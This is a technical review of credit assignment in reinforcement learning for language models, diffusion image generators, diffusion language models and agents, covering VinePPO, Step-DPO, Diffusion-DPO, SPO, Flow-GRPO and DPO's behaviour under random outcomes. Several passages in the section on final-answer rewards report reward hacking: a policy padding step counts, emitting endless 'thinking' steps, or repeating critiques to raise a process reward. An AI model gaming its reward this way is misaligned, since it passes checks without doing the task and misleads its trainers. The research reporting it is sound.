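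### Estimating value by restarting

Step-level credit doesn't require a learned scorer. Since a language model's state is its text so far, training can return to any intermediate point by feeding that text back into the model. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) used this to replace PPO's value network. It sampled nine continuations from each intermediate point, used their average reward as that point's value, and credited every token in a step with the resulting change in value.

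Suppose we sample nine continuations from the prompt and nine after each of the first two steps. Three succeed from the prompt, three after the first step and eight after the second, and the third step completes a correct answer. The values are 0.33, 0.33, 0.89 and 1, so the three steps have advantages of 0, 0.56 and 0.11. These add up to 0.67, the advantage of the whole response over the prompt's value.

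VinePPO's estimates are unbiased but noisy. With nine continuations and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 17 percentage points. PPO's value network was still less accurate. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested both methods with a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, using averages over 256 continuations as the reference values. The network's estimates came within 0.05 of the reference at most about 65% of the time, compared with 70 to 90% for VinePPO. For most of training, the network was little better than chance at identifying the best of five possible next steps. These results support the earlier suspicion that PPO did poorly against simpler methods more because its value estimates were bad than because accurate credit assignment doesn't help.

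In experiments with two models trained on GSM8K and MATH, VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO, and its lead was larger on MATH. Every method used 64 training responses per question. VinePPO also had higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy.

The extra continuations made each round of training up to twice as slow for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as slow for the 1.1-billion-parameter one. But VinePPO needed fewer rounds, so on the same hardware it reached PPO's best accuracy 1.5 times faster with the larger model and 3 times faster with the smaller one. These speedups are over PPO, which already tries to give each token its own credit. The comparisons with GRPO and RLOO, which share one score across the response, used the same number of training responses for each method but not the same total amount of generated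 text, so they don't show whether GRPO could have caught up by using the same amount of computation to train on more responses.

The amount of extra text also rises quickly with response length. For a response with ten equal steps, generating nine continuations from the prompt and nine from each of the nine points between steps produces 90 continuations, or about 50 full responses' worth of text. Doubling the number of steps doubles both the number of restarts and the average length of a continuation, so the extra text quadruples. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes methods that restart less often. SPO estimates one advantage for each larger segment, such as setting up an equation, and TEMPO branches only at selected decision points.

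### Pairs that differ at one step

DPO can also compare single steps. In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) collected wrong solutions and used people or GPT-4 to find the first mistake in each. They then had the model continue from just before the mistake until it reached the right answer, and kept the first step of that continuation as the preferred one. The preferred step and the mistaken step follow the same correct beginning.

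One problem is to find the smallest positive $x$ for which $x + 4609$ and 2104 leave the same remainder when divided by 12. Both solutions correctly reach $-2505$. The rejected step then adds 12 × 210 and gets 30 instead of 15. The preferred step finds a remainder of −9 and adds 12 to get 3, the correct answer.

Step-DPO uses the DPO loss with the shared steps added to the prompt. Ordinary DPO already cancels these shared steps, as in the earlier "2+2=" example. But Step-DPO also leaves out everything after the compared steps, so it doesn't penalise later reasoning that follows correctly from a mistake.

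Lai and colleagues compared the two methods on MATH with 5,000 training pairs each.

| Model | Before preference training | DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 54.8% | 55.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2-72B | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.1% |

MATH has 5,000 test problems, so chance could produce a difference of about one point. The larger model's gain of 1.6 points over DPO is therefore more convincing than the smaller model's 0.8. The two methods used the same number of pairs, but Step-DPO needed extra work to locate each mistake and find a corrected step. When GPT-4 wrote the corrected steps, the smaller model reached only 55.1%. Lai and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 writing text that the smaller model was unlikely to produce.

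Step-DPO learns only from the first wrong step, while *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) uses automatically generated rewards for every step. *GPO* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for comparing steps after a shared beginning. If both steps come from the reference policy and the one with the higher advantage is always preferred, minimizing GPO's loss gives the same policy as imitating the reference policy with each step weighted by $e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is the step's advantage. With $\beta = 0.1$, a step that raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points gets about 7.4 times the weight of one that leaves it unchanged. Because $A$ is the advantage under the reference policy, the result can differ from the optimal policy, as in the earlier example of a rarely taken path with a high reward.

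In the *GPO* experiments, the GPO version of DPO beat ordinary DPO on all seven reported scores, by 1.1 to 6.7 points. Each of the two largest gains was from 20.0% to 26.7%, which would be only two more correct answers on a 30-question test.

### The case for final-answer rewards

Training on final answers alone can produce large gains in reasoning. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with GRPO. Programs checked mathematical answers and ran tests on code, and a smaller set of rules checked the format. During training, the model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A majority vote over several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model also learned to write longer solutions, check its work and try alternatives, although it was not directly rewarded for these habits.

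Each of the 10,400 training steps sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million responses in all. At that scale, even a noisy shared score can gradually favour useful choices, if the model sometimes succeeds and a program can detect those successes.

DeepSeek tried step rewards early in the project. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, the team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. Using a learned step scorer also led to reward hacking, in which the policy gets high scores without doing the task well, and retraining the scorer complicated the process. A separate attempt to guide a search through partial solutions failed because the model that estimated their value was hard to train.

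Human step labels have similar problems. Uesato and colleagues removed about 20% of their labelled data because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous. Lightman and colleagues needed 800,000 labels, although they estimated in a simulation that choosing convincing wrong answers for labelling made the process 2.6 times as efficient. Labelling everything after a mistake as wrong would also penalise a model that writes "wait" and corrects itself.

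Step scores are especially easy for a model to exploit when they are added up. Suppose a scorer gives 0.9 to every plausible step and 0.1 to a wrong one. A correct solution with three steps earns 2.7, but a wrong solution with five plausible steps and one mistake earns 4.6. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a model keeps producing "thinking" steps without solving the problem. PURE, the method in *Stop Summation* (2025), scores a response by its worst step instead, which gives 0.9 to the correct solution and 0.1 to the wrong one. Rewarding changes in the estimated chance of success would also remove the benefit of padding, because a step that doesn't change the estimate earns no reward. Neither correction helps if the scorer is confidently wrong about every step.

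Models also exploit process rewards outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that was trained to judge responses and given a process reward for writing critiques similar to people's. Late in training, the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell, because the model was repeating the same critiques. The researchers changed the scoring instructions to check for repetition.

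These failures are strong evidence against learned step scorers, but weaker evidence against step-level credit. DeepSeek also rejected learned outcome scorers for reasoning tasks, because the policy could exploit them. When it later trained R1 to be helpful and harmless, it used learned preference rewards only for that stage's last 400 of 1,700 training steps, since longer use could lead to reward hacking. VinePPO avoids exploitable learned scorers by deriving each reasoning step's credit from exact checks of final answers, which DeepSeek also used.

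Final-answer rewards also don't control the quality of the reasoning. R1-Zero's text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. When training R1, DeepSeek added a reward for using one language, which made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance. The AIME results show that final-answer rewards can produce high accuracy, but they don't measure how many right answers relied on wrong steps.

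### Dense feedback from a teacher or the model itself

A stronger model can give feedback on every token. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and the teacher calculates the probability it would have given each token in the same place. The token's reward is $\log[\pi_T(y_t \mid s_t)/\pi(y_t \mid s_t)]$, where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi$ the student. If the student gives "5" a probability of 0.3 after "2+2=" and the teacher gives it 0.001, the reward is −5.7. If both then give "odd" a probability of 0.9, its reward is zero. Unlike DPO's feedback, this can penalize a mistaken token without penalizing the tokens that follow from it.

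Adding these rewards gives another link between the bandit and sequential formulations:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\log \frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The right-hand side is the usual whole-response objective with $\beta = 1$ and the log-ratio between teacher and reference policy as the reward. Its optimal policy is the teacher, so feedback on each token can help the student match the teacher faster but doesn't change the optimum. To do better than the teacher, the student needs another source of reward, such as a check of the final answer. The student can also learn the teacher's mistakes, because the reward measures agreement with the teacher, not correctness.

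DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models, which reasoned better than the original instruction-tuned versions. This result shows the value of a strong teacher, but it doesn't separate the effect of dense feedback from that of better training data. A fair comparison of compute would also include the teacher's training, unless a suitable teacher already exists.

Other methods get token rewards without a stronger teacher. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PRIME, which uses a second language model's log-ratios as token rewards, similar to the implicit rewards in DPO. PRIME needs no step labels because it trains the second model on a program's checks of final answers. It keeps updating that model with new answers as the policy trains, which reduces the risk that the policy drifts into text the second model has never seen. SPRO derives its step scores from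 the model being trained. Zhang reports that it was 3.4 times as efficient to train as GRPO, a gain in speed.

Longer reasoning contains more choices for step-level credit to distinguish, but estimating that credit also takes more computation. DeepSeek-R1's answers on the 2025 AIME averaged about 23,000 tokens, while VinePPO's experiments limited answers to 1,024. With steps of the same size, restarting from each step of a response 22 times as long would require roughly 500 times as much extra text. Zhang argues that a shared score can still work for a single long answer because only a few of its choices are critical.

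## Can an image made by many denoising steps be treated as one action?

A complete denoising chain can be treated mathematically as one action because a diffusion model can compute the chain's probability. It cannot compute the probability of the finished image, because countless chains could have produced it. Most preference methods for images give every denoising step the same label or score, and this is enough to improve images considerably. Scoring the steps separately can speed up training, but only if the scorer can judge unfinished images.

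### The image and the chain

A denoising chain runs from random noise, $x_T$, to the finished image, $x_0$. At each step, a network uses the current image and the caption $c$ to predict the average of the next image, and the sampler adds a little fresh noise around that average. The next image therefore follows a normal distribution, whose density is easy to calculate. Multiplying the densities of the steps gives the density of the whole chain:

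$$p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c) = p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$$

The density of the finished image adds up all the chains that end in it:

$$p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) = \int p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)\, dx_{1:T}$$

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) point out in *DPOK* that this integral has no known closed form. Suppose a model first draws rough sketch A with probability 0.6 or rough sketch B with probability 0.4, and these lead to a particular finished image with probabilities 0.1 and 0.3. The two chains have probabilities 0.06 and 0.12, so the image's probability is their sum, 0.18. A 50-step chain has 49 intermediate images. With only ten possibilities for each, the sum would have $10^{49}$ terms, and real images have far more possibilities. An ordinary language model avoids this problem because only one series of partial texts leads to each response.

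The KL penalty raises the same difficulty. Fan and colleagues wanted to limit how far the distribution of finished images could move, but they couldn't compute that divergence. Instead, they penalised the sum of the divergences at each step, which they proved is at least as large as the divergence for finished images. The difference comes from changes in how the model reaches each image.

This larger penalty doesn't necessarily change which policy is best. If the reward depends only on the finished image, the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities for the chains that lead to each image. The same is true of different strings that execute the same agent command.

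The starting noise is an exception, because the policy doesn't choose it. Suppose the reference policy makes a good image 80% of the time from one starting point and 20% from another, and the two are equally likely. A good image has a reward of 1, a bad one has 0, and $\beta$ is 1. If the policy could choose among finished images directly, the optimal policy would make a good image 73% of the time. When the starting point is fixed for it, the optimal policy makes a good image 92% of the time from the first and 40% from the second, or 66% on average. The gap shrinks if the later steps add enough randomness that the finished image hardly depends on the starting noise.

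### Weighting finished images or training on chains

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* compared its method, DDPO, with reward-weighted regression, which treats the finished image as the action. Reward-weighted regression generates a batch of images, trains on them with the ordinary denoising loss, weighted toward images with higher rewards, and repeats.

The denoising loss adds noise to a finished image and measures how well the network predicts a slightly cleaner version. This gives only a bound on the image's log-probability, so the researchers regard reward-weighted regression as a very approximate way to maximise reward. DDPO instead uses the exact density of each step in the chains the model sampled.

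"Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning" fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4, an image generator, on three tasks: making images that compress to small files, making images whose files stay large, and scoring well with a model that predicts people's aesthetic ratings. DDPO clearly outperformed reward-weighted regression on all three for the same number of reward evaluations.

This result supports using the denoising chain rather than the final image as the unit of probability, but the methods compared also differ in how they treat bad images. Reward-weighted regression never uses negative weights, so it can favour good images but can't directly push the model away from bad ones, whereas a policy gradient can. The result also doesn't support giving each step separate credit, because DDPO multiplies every step's gradient by the same final reward.

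DDPO also improved how well images matched captions such as "a dolphin riding a bike". The original model never succeeded on that caption, so training on it alone would probably have taught the model nothing. The model improved on it by applying what it had learned from other animals and activities. The images also became more like cartoons, although nobody had asked for that. Fan and colleagues similarly found that reinforcement learning on chains generally gave better caption matching and image quality than reward-weighted training, but their reward-weighted training had the further disadvantage of using a fixed set of images from the original model.

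### How Diffusion-DPO turns one label into many

DPO needs the ratio of an output's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy, but a diffusion model cannot compute this ratio for a finished image. Diffusion-DPO (2023) works around this problem in four stages.

Treating the denoising chain as one action begins with assigning the reward to the whole chain instead of the image. *A Dense Reward View on Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion with Preference* (Yang, Chen and Zhou, 2024) calls this a "bandit assumption" because one hidden reward function evaluates the entire chain. The reward in the bandit solution is then $\beta$ times the chain's log-ratio, plus a constant that cancels when comparing two chains with the same caption.

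The chain's log-ratio is the sum of its steps' log-ratios. Let $m_t$ be the log-ratio at step $t$ of the preferred chain minus the log-ratio at the same step of the rejected chain. The DPO loss for the pair is then $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\sum_t m_t\big)$.

Computing this loss would mean running the network on every step of both chains at each update. Diffusion-DPO avoids that with Jensen's inequality, as Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization*. Written out with the number of steps $T$, the bound is

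$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t\Big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log\sigma\big(\beta T m_t\big)$$

The right-hand side is an average over steps, so each update can use one randomly chosen step.

The last stage is needed because preference datasets usually contain finished images without the denoising chains that produced them. Diffusion-DPO adds fresh noise to the two finished images and treats the results as points on their chains. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) describes this as a surrogate for the real denoising steps and proposes comparing the real steps instead. Adding fresh noise is an accurate substitute only to the extent that the model's denoising reverses the process of adding noise.

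Let $e_\theta$ be the policy's squared error in predicting the slightly cleaner image, $e_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy's error, and $\sigma_t^2$ the variance of the step. The loss at noise level $t$ becomes

$$-\log\sigma\Big(-\frac{\beta T}{2\sigma_t^2}\big[(e_\theta^w - e_{\mathrm{ref}}^w) - (e_\theta^l - e_{\mathrm{ref}}^l)\big]\Big)$$

where $w$ marks the preferred image and $l$ the rejected one. The loss falls when the policy improves on the reference policy more for the preferred image than for the rejected one.

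The bound changes what the label means, because it applies the label to each noise level separately instead of to the whole chain. Suppose a chain has two steps and $\beta m_t$ is 0.5 at both. The original loss and the bound are then both 0.31. If the two values are instead 1.5 and −0.5, the total is still 1 and the original loss is still 0.31, but the bound rises to 0.68. The bound penalises a worse step even when other steps make up for it, which a reward for the whole chain would allow.

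### Is every step of a preferred image better?

D3PO reaches a similar loss by assuming that every step of the preferred chain is better. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* and justified the assumption by analogy with games in which every move of the winner earns +1 and every move of the loser −1. They trained on one step at a time because they estimated that ordinary DPO on a whole chain of at least 20 steps would need more than 100 gigabytes of graphics memory. Unlike Diffusion-DPO, D3PO samples its own chains and trains on their real steps.

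The mathematics behind D3PO fits the first step better than the later ones. Both chains start from the same noise, but after the first step they are in different states, so the chain with the higher total reward can still contain steps with lower advantages.

Liang and colleagues compare two images for the caption "A cat jumps on a dog". People preferred the one with the better layout, but the cat's leg in that image merges into the dog's body. Copying that preference label to the late denoising steps, which settle the details, would favour the worse details.

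*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) looked for such conflicts in Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of people's choices between images. Nearly half of the preferred images had lower predicted aesthetic scores than the rejected ones, and about 40% matched the caption less well according to CLIP, a model that compares images with text. More than 70% were worse on at least one of these measures. This is about what we would expect if the two measures were unrelated, so part of the disagreement may come from inaccurate scores. The analysis also compared finished images, so it is only indirect evidence that the better image might change as noise increases.

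Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*. At each denoising step, they predicted the finished image and scored the prediction with PickScore, a model trained on people's choices. In their example, two chains for the same caption ended with nearly equal scores, but one had dipped early and recovered while the other had dropped sharply later, and their scores crossed several times. Some of the dips may reflect errors in scoring blurry predictions, but it's unlikely that one chain was better at every step.

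Training can succeed even though the assumption is often wrong, because updates to steps that don't affect people's preferences tend to cancel. On the file-size and aesthetic tasks, D3PO trained only on which of two images scored higher, yet it did nearly as well as methods that trained on the scores themselves. In a test with human labels, people judged which model's images best matched 300 captions. D3PO received 55.7% of the preferences, compared with 18.7% for reward-weighted training and 14.7% for the original model.

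### Comparing one step at a time

Liang and colleagues proposed step-by-step preference optimization (SPO), which compares images at each denoising step instead of copying labels from finished images. SPO samples four possible next images from the current one. A scorer rates them, and the best and worst form a DPO pair. One of the four, chosen at random, becomes the starting point for the next step. Because both images in a pair come from the same noisy image, they differ mainly in detail.

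The scorer still depends on the assumption that SPO was meant to avoid. To train it, Liang and colleagues added equal noise to two finished images and assumed that people would still prefer the same one. They also skipped comparisons between candidates in roughly the first quarter of the noise range, because very noisy images are hard to judge.

LPO, the method in *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization*, uses a diffusion model as the scorer, which has already learned to interpret noisy images. The researchers trained the scorer on about a third of Pick-a-Pic, after removing most pairs in which the preferred image was clearly worse in some respect.

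The table gives the LPO paper's results for SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion. GenEval tests whether images contain the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. The last column gives total training time in hours on one A100 graphics processor.

| Method | PickScore | Aesthetic score | GenEval | A100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SDXL | 21.65 | 5.92 | 49.4 | – |
| Diffusion-DPO | 22.22 | 5.94 | 57.8 | 2,560 |
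| SPO | 22.70 | 6.34 | 50.5 | 234 |
| LPO | 22.86 | 6.36 | 59.3 | 92 |

SPO made images more attractive but barely improved their content, while Diffusion-DPO did the opposite. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern on GenEval and attributed it to SPO's design, which doesn't fully capture changes in layout. The PickScore column favours SPO somewhat, because SPO's scorer started as a copy of PickScore.

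The two step-level methods took much less time to train. Liang and colleagues give an even higher figure for Diffusion-DPO, 4,800 hours, but on either figure SPO took less than a tenth of the time. Besides better labels, differences in the training setup could also explain the gap. SPO trained a small set of added parameters on images it generated from 4,000 captions, whereas Diffusion-DPO used a fixed dataset of more than 800,000 image pairs.

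SPO and LPO reached opposite conclusions about training on the noisiest steps. In SPO's experiments with Stable Diffusion 1.5, including these steps lowered PickScore from 21.4 to 19.8, below the original model's 20.5. With LPO's scorer, training on only the noisiest fifth of the range gave 21.5, close to the 21.7 from training on the full range. Training on only the least noisy steps gave 20.5, no improvement on the original model. The noisiest steps therefore seem to strongly affect overall quality, but training on them helps only if the scorer can distinguish good noisy images from bad ones.

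A single step can also change the image too little to judge. For SDXL, Liang and colleagues ran each of the four candidates forward for four steps before comparing them, which raised PickScore from 22.85 to 23.06. If they ran the candidates all the way to finished images, they would be comparing complete chains again.

### Giving early steps more weight

Early denoising steps settle the layout because large shapes emerge from the noise before fine details. Savani and colleagues write the strength of a pattern relative to the noise as

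$$\mathrm{SNR}_t(k) = \Big(\frac{1-t}{t}\Big)^2 \frac{1}{|k|^{\alpha}}$$

where $t$ runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for a finished image, $k$ is the pattern's spatial frequency, which is higher for finer detail, and $\alpha$ describes how quickly natural images lose power at high frequencies. If $\alpha$ is 2, a pattern with a frequency of 1 is as strong as the noise at $t = 0.5$. A pattern ten times finer reaches that point only at $t = 0.09$.

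Yang, Chen and Zhou use this order without training a step scorer. They assume that each step has its own hidden reward and that people judge a chain by the discounted sum of these rewards. Their loss multiplies the log-ratio of each step by $\gamma^t$, where $t$ counts from the start of denoising. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and 50 steps, the first ten steps carry 65% of the weight. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 weights every step equally, which gives the loss for a whole-chain reward. They report results competitive with strong earlier methods.

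Discounting applies the same step weights to every image. It can represent the general importance of layout, but it cannot identify the step where a particular chain went wrong. It also puts little weight on late steps, even when people rejected an image for its details.

*Preference Alignment for Diffusion Model via Explicit Denoised Distribution Estimation* (2024) instead gives priority to the middle denoising steps. It reports that training on half of the steps worked about as well as training on all of them, while training on only a tenth gave no clear improvement. The CLIP score, used as the measure, rose from 0.320 to 0.331 with all steps. The best steps to emphasise may therefore depend on both the measure and the method.

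### Flow models and GRPO

Many newer image generators use flow matching, which trains a network to predict the direction in which a noisy image should move. The usual sampler follows these directions without adding noise, so the same starting noise always produces the same image. This is efficient, but *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) points out that it conflicts with reinforcement learning, which has to try different actions. SPO couldn't use such a sampler either, because all four of its candidates would be identical.

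*Flow-GRPO* (2025) solves this by adding random noise at each step and correcting the predicted direction so that, in the ideal continuous process, the distribution of images at every noise level stays the same. Each step is then sampled from a normal distribution, as in DDPO, and GRPO can compare several images for one caption. To save time, Flow-GRPO trains with only ten denoising steps. The images are low quality, but still good enough to tell which chains are better.

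Flow-GRPO gives every denoising step the finished image's advantage, and that was enough for a large improvement. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) lists GenEval scores of 0.63 for the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 0.95 after Flow-GRPO training, compared with 0.84 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Savani and colleagues object that a shared advantage can reward an early mistake that later steps correct. This can happen in a single chain, but the shared advantage adds noise without changing the average direction of the update, as it does for tokens in a text response.

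Stepwise-Flow-GRPO reduces this noise by predicting the finished image at every step and scoring the prediction. Each step's credit is the change in score it causes. Suppose the predicted score starts at 0.50 and is 0.45, 0.80 and 0.90 after each of three steps. The steps get credits of −0.05, 0.35 and 0.10, which add up to the total improvement of 0.40. All chains in a group share the same initial noise and so have the same starting score, which means the chain whose finished image scores highest also has the largest total credit.

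If the predicted score equalled the expected score of the finished image, this change would be the step's true advantage. VinePPO applies the same idea to text but averages several random continuations, whereas Stepwise-Flow-GRPO uses one deterministic prediction. Predicting the image with one to three extra denoising steps gave noisy scores that made training worse. Five steps worked well, and more than five added little. When the prediction is wrong, the method can penalise a step that makes a better final image possible, because it gives a step no credit for later gains. Savani and colleagues also tried giving each step partial credit for later gains, but this didn't work as well.

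Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained on PickScore and tested on GenEval, with and without classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique that makes images follow the caption more closely.

| Training | GenEval without guidance | GenEval with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Stepwise-Flow-GRPO | 0.60 | 0.71 |

With guidance, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO's largest gains over Flow-GRPO were in counting objects, from 0.64 to 0.70, and placing them correctly, from 0.24 to 0.29. Without guidance, there was no overall gain. The clearer benefit was speed, as it learned faster per update with every reward tested and also learned faster in elapsed time, despite predicting and scoring extra images. It ended with a higher reward in three of four settings.

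Two related methods avoid that extra work. Savani and colleagues report that TempFlow-GRPO multiplies the finished image's advantage by a weight chosen in advance for each noise level, and that Granular-GRPO trains only on the first half of the steps. But stepwise credit hasn't become standard, and *AdaGRPO* (June 2026) still gives every step the same advantage.

### A return to finished images

*Advantage Weighted Matching* uses the pretraining loss and weights it by each finished image's advantage. DiffusionNFT, another method from 2025, uses the same kind of loss to contrast high-scoring images with low-scoring ones. Like Diffusion-DPO, both methods add fresh noise to finished images, so they don't have to store chains or compute step probabilities. They can also generate images with a deterministic sampler.

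These methods resemble the reward-weighted regression that DDPO outperformed in 2023, but they can also push the model away from poor images. DDPO's advantage in that comparison therefore doesn't prove that training on finished images is inherently worse.

Training on finished images can reduce noise in the training target. For a chain with a positive advantage, DDPO moves the network's prediction towards the next image that the sampler drew, including its random noise. The pretraining loss instead uses the average cleaner image implied by the finished image, which is a steadier target. However, methods that train on finished images don't use the exact probabilities that make DDPO's gradient correct on average, and they still apply the same score to every noise level.

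### Diffusion language models

Masked diffusion language models also generate by denoising. They start with every token of the answer hidden and reveal some at each step. The order can vary, so many routes lead to the same answer. As *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains, the answer's exact probability is a sum over all these routes, just as for an image.

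Suppose a model reveals a two-word answer one word at a time, in random order. If it starts with the first word, the words have probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, with a product of 0.20. If it starts with the second, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.8, with a product of 0.08. The answer's probability is the average of the two products, 0.14. A 200-token answer has about $10^{375}$ possible orders to average over.

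Most methods replace the exact log-probability with the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which averages the logarithms of the products instead of the products themselves. In the example, this corresponds to a probability of 0.126 instead of 0.14. To estimate the ELBO for a longer answer, the algorithm hides a random share $t$ of the tokens and has the model predict them:

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,y_t}\Big[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_t, x)\Big] \;\le\; \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

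Here $y_t$ is the partly masked answer. *GDSD* (2026) reports that four random maskings can be enough for effective training. Computing the probability of every step would take 100 runs of the network for an answer generated in 100 steps.

*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) concludes that the whole answer should be one action. Its method, ESPO, compares the ELBO of the complete answer under the current and old policies. The ELBO is a sum with one term per token, and earlier methods treated each term as that token's log-probability. The paper argues that only the total is a valid bound and that using the terms separately made token-level training unstable.

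The argument against using separate terms is sound, but the total has its own weakness. A policy update depends on the ratio of two probabilities, and a ratio of two lower bounds can be too high or too low. Suppose an answer's true probability hasn't changed, but the ELBO was 0.5 below the true log-probability under the old policy and is 0.1 below it under the new one. The estimated ratio is then $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.49, instead of 1. Lowering the ELBO of a bad answer also doesn't guarantee that the answer becomes less likely, so *SPG* (2025) uses an upper bound as well. *GDSD* warns that error in the ELBO can cause training to collapse.

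In *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages*, Kunde, Doudi and colleagues (2026) treat each denoising step as an action, as DDPO does for images. They derive a policy gradient that uses only the steps' own probabilities and advantages, so training doesn't need the probability of the whole answer. To save compute, they train only on steps selected using the model's uncertainty. They estimate a step's advantage by having the model fill in all the remaining tokens at once and scoring the result. This takes much less compute than generating full continuations, but it is likely to be least reliable early on, when most of the answer is still hidden and the model has to predict many tokens independently of one another.

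## What goes wrong when chance affects an agent's trajectory?

An agent's run includes replies that the agent did not choose, such as search results or a customer's answers. If those replies are partly random, a run can score well because the agent chose well or was lucky. DPO can fail to separate the two even with unlimited data, and training an agent to imitate the highest-scoring runs can teach it to take bad risks. REINFORCE on whole runs avoids both errors because the effect of luck averages out over many runs, although luck still makes each update noisier.

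### The luck term

Random transitions add an extra term to the telescoping identity, because the soft Bellman equation uses the average value of the possible next states, but the run visits only one of them:

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = \beta\sum_t \log\frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + V^*(x) + \sum_t \Big(V^*(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big)$$

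Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) derived this identity for agents that use tools in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*. The last sum measures luck by comparing the value of each state the agent reached with the average value of the states it could have reached after the same action.

The luck term can be zero even when a reply is random. In the earlier example, where an agent asks which of two files contains a bug, both replies lead to states of equal value if the agent can repair either file equally well. A random timestamp in a tool's output also changes the text without changing the agent's prospects.

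Xiong and colleagues show that, with at least 90% probability, the size of the luck term is at most four times the square root of the summed variances of the next states' values. If each of 16 replies changes the value with a standard deviation of 0.1, the limit is 1.6 points.

### A safe action and a gamble

Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 10 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The reference policy chooses each half the time, and $\beta$ is 1. The gamble's average reward is 2, so the optimal policy gambles with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or 73%. The value of the starting state is $\log(0.5e^1 + 0.5e^2) = 1.62$.

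| Outcome | Log-ratio of the action | Starting value | Luck | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | −0.62 | 1.62 | 0 | 1 |
| Gamble, won | 0.38 | 1.62 | 8 | 10 |
| Gamble, lost | 0.38 | 1.62 | −2 | 0 |

Winning and losing gambles have the same log-ratio because the agent made the same choice in both. Only luck separates their rewards.

When applied to whole runs, the bandit formula multiplies each run's reference probability by the exponential of its reward. Winning gambles have a weight of $0.1e^{10}$, or about 2,200, compared with 0.4 for losing gambles and 1.4 for safe runs. A policy that imitates the reweighted runs gambles 99.9% of the time but still wins only one gamble in five.

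DPO makes a different error. Suppose people compare safe runs with gambles according to the Bradley-Terry model. They prefer a winning gamble almost every time and a losing one 27% of the time, so the gamble's overall win rate is

$$0.2\,\sigma(10-1) + 0.8\,\sigma(0-1) = 0.415$$

The DPO loss is smallest when the policy reproduces this win rate, which here means gambling 41.5% of the time.

| Policy | Chance of gambling | Average reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
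|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Optimal | 73.1% | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| Reweighted runs | 99.9% | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| DPO | 41.5% | 1.42 | 1.40 |

Reweighting and DPO both do worse than the untrained reference policy on the objective they are supposed to maximise. Reweighting earns a high average reward here only because the gamble is worth taking. If the chance of winning were 5%, the gamble's average reward would be 0.5 and the optimal policy would take it 38% of the time, but the reweighted policy would still take it 99.8% of the time.

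### Why DPO learns the win rate

At first sight, DPO seems safe in a random environment. The probability of a run is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's reply probabilities. The reply probabilities are the same under the trained and reference policies, so they cancel from the log-ratio:

$$\log\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)} = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

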